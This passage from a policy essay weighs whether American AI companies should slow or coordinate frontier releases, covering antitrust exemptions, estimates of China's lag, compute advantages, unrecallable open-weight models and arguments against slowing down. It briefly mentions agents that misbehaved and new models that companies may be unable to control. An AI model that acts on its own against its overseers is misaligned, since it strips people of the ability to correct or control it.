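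Amodei suggested in September that the government should mediate, or at least enable, talks between companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but accept that companies need some way to hold safety talks.

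Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance or quick review letters. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than participants in the debate suggest. He is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, which don't limit what anyone sells. A common release date does limit what companies can sell, so a law is the safest way to set one.

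### How far behind China is

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and estimates of how far they trail American ones vary. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months. In October Epoch AI found that models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In November Amodei said American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months.

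These figures are more consistent than they look. Raschka compared publicly available models, and Anthropic's internal models were roughly two to four months ahead of its public ones. If Chinese companies' internal models aren't similarly ahead of their public ones, adding those two to four months to Raschka's three gives a gap of five to seven months, well within the AI Futures Project's range.

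The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the current lead of four to eight months because Chinese companies train on American models' answers and use methods that Americans discovered. If they took a year to close that gap, they would be advancing at a third to two-thirds of today's speed without American work to learn from.

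Slower American releases would slow Chinese companies too, though not by much if American companies kept developing models at the same pace. Moving from monthly to half-yearly releases would make the newest public model two and a half months older on average, so anyone training a model on its answers would learn from an older one. Research ideas would still reach China through papers and staff who change jobs.

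A release calendar could also make Chinese models more attractive to customers. If American companies' internal models are about three months ahead of their public ones, a Chinese model three months behind the public frontier is about six months behind the best internal models. If the American companies all released in the same two windows each year, their public models would be about two and a half months behind their internal ones on release day and eight and a half months behind just before the next release. The Chinese model would then be the best on the market for the last two and a half months of every half-year, assuming Chinese progress didn't slow. Staggered dates look much better for competition with China, because if three equally good American companies took turns, one of them would always have a better model on sale than the Chinese one.

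### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues that America's most important advantage is its computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

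The argument works for moderate slowdowns. If the Chinese company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capability research, the American company could match it with about 19 per cent of its own. But if the American company set aside the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety research, it would have only 5 per cent left for capability research and could not keep up.

Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, Parrack adds, the United States could run about nine times as many as China, so it might have several AI systems defending against each one that China used to attack. Slowing down might also set companies back less than it seems. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these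 problems. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could gain much of the American lead overnight.

One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies remain rivals. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats this as the main question, because a country needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the best. According to the paper, China already has enough chips for training runs on the scale of recent American ones, but not the millions that a frontier model may need by 2030.

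If the largest American company had a quarter of the country's compute, it would have only 2.25 times as much as a single pooled Chinese project. If the Chinese project used 66 per cent of its compute for research, the company would need to use 29 per cent of its own to match it. That is still feasible, but it leaves the company much less room to slow down.

Another objection is that export controls might fail while America is going slowly, and a pace rule that relies on America's compute advantage over China needs them to work. The size of that advantage is already uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of the compute it counted and China 12, a little over six to one, while the essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used ten to one. Anthropic warns in a scenario for 2028 that Chinese companies could catch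 up if Washington left gaps in the controls and did nothing about copying.

The last objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. But the American companies would have to notice in time, and a Chinese company could keep its best model secret, as American companies do. An interval or cap that an agency can relax quickly is safer in this respect than one that only Congress can change.

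### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese companies publish many of their best models as downloadable weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. This limits what an American delay can achieve. The US government could stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model, but it could not stop a criminal from running it on rented machines abroad.

A hold on an American model therefore protects people from misuse only until a freely available model can do the same things. In cybersecurity, that gives defenders six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's October figure. A shorter hold can also give them a useful head start, as the one on Mythos Preview did. If a hold lasted longer than those six to seven months, attackers would have the ability anyway, while law-abiding customers would still be waiting for the American model. When the government withdrew Fable 5 in June,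 the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find the same vulnerabilities.

The limit is weaker for holds that guard against models acting on their own. If an American company isn't sure it can control its newest model, the existence of a Chinese model six months behind doesn't make the newest one safer to run.

Publishing research or models openly can also affect how fast companies race. Gan finds that if every company published its research immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish later and less completely. Qi points out that when a weaker company gives its model away, the leader may hurry to earn what it can before prices fall. Chinese open models may therefore be speeding up American releases.

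A required interval between releases would be hardest to justify on competitive grounds for American open-weight models. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as spreading cheap, "good enough" open models around the world, along with the rest of its technology. Delaying the American alternatives would leave that market to China. But open-weight models also need the most care before release, so allowing each release once the model passes a test would suit them better than a fixed schedule.

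### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration's best argument is that competition is working. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March that America was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that their weekly leapfrogging was a blessing too (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Customers get better models without waiting, and every company has to keep improving. A release calendar would deliberately end this. The companies asking for slower development also have the most to lose from new rivals, so Ferguson's suspicion of them is reasonable even if their fears are sincere.

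The administration also cares about which country's technology the world adopts. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case in November 2025, before the debate about pacing began. He said that China was only "nanoseconds behind" and that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Developers who build products on one country's models and chips have a reason to keep using them, so a few months without a competitive American model could have effects that last for years. Parekh writes that Huang and Amodei have disagreed about China and open source all year.

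Huang has a financial interest because Nvidia sells the chips. Parekh notes that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for them, while Amodei's preferred capability thresholds would not. Huang could still be right about developers, but his argument counts more against delaying releases than against slowing research, because developers choose among the models they can use today. If American companies did less research and used the spare chips to serve customers more cheaply, they might win more developers, at least until Chinese models caught up. A release calendar that held back finished models would put American companies at a disadvantage from the first delayed release.
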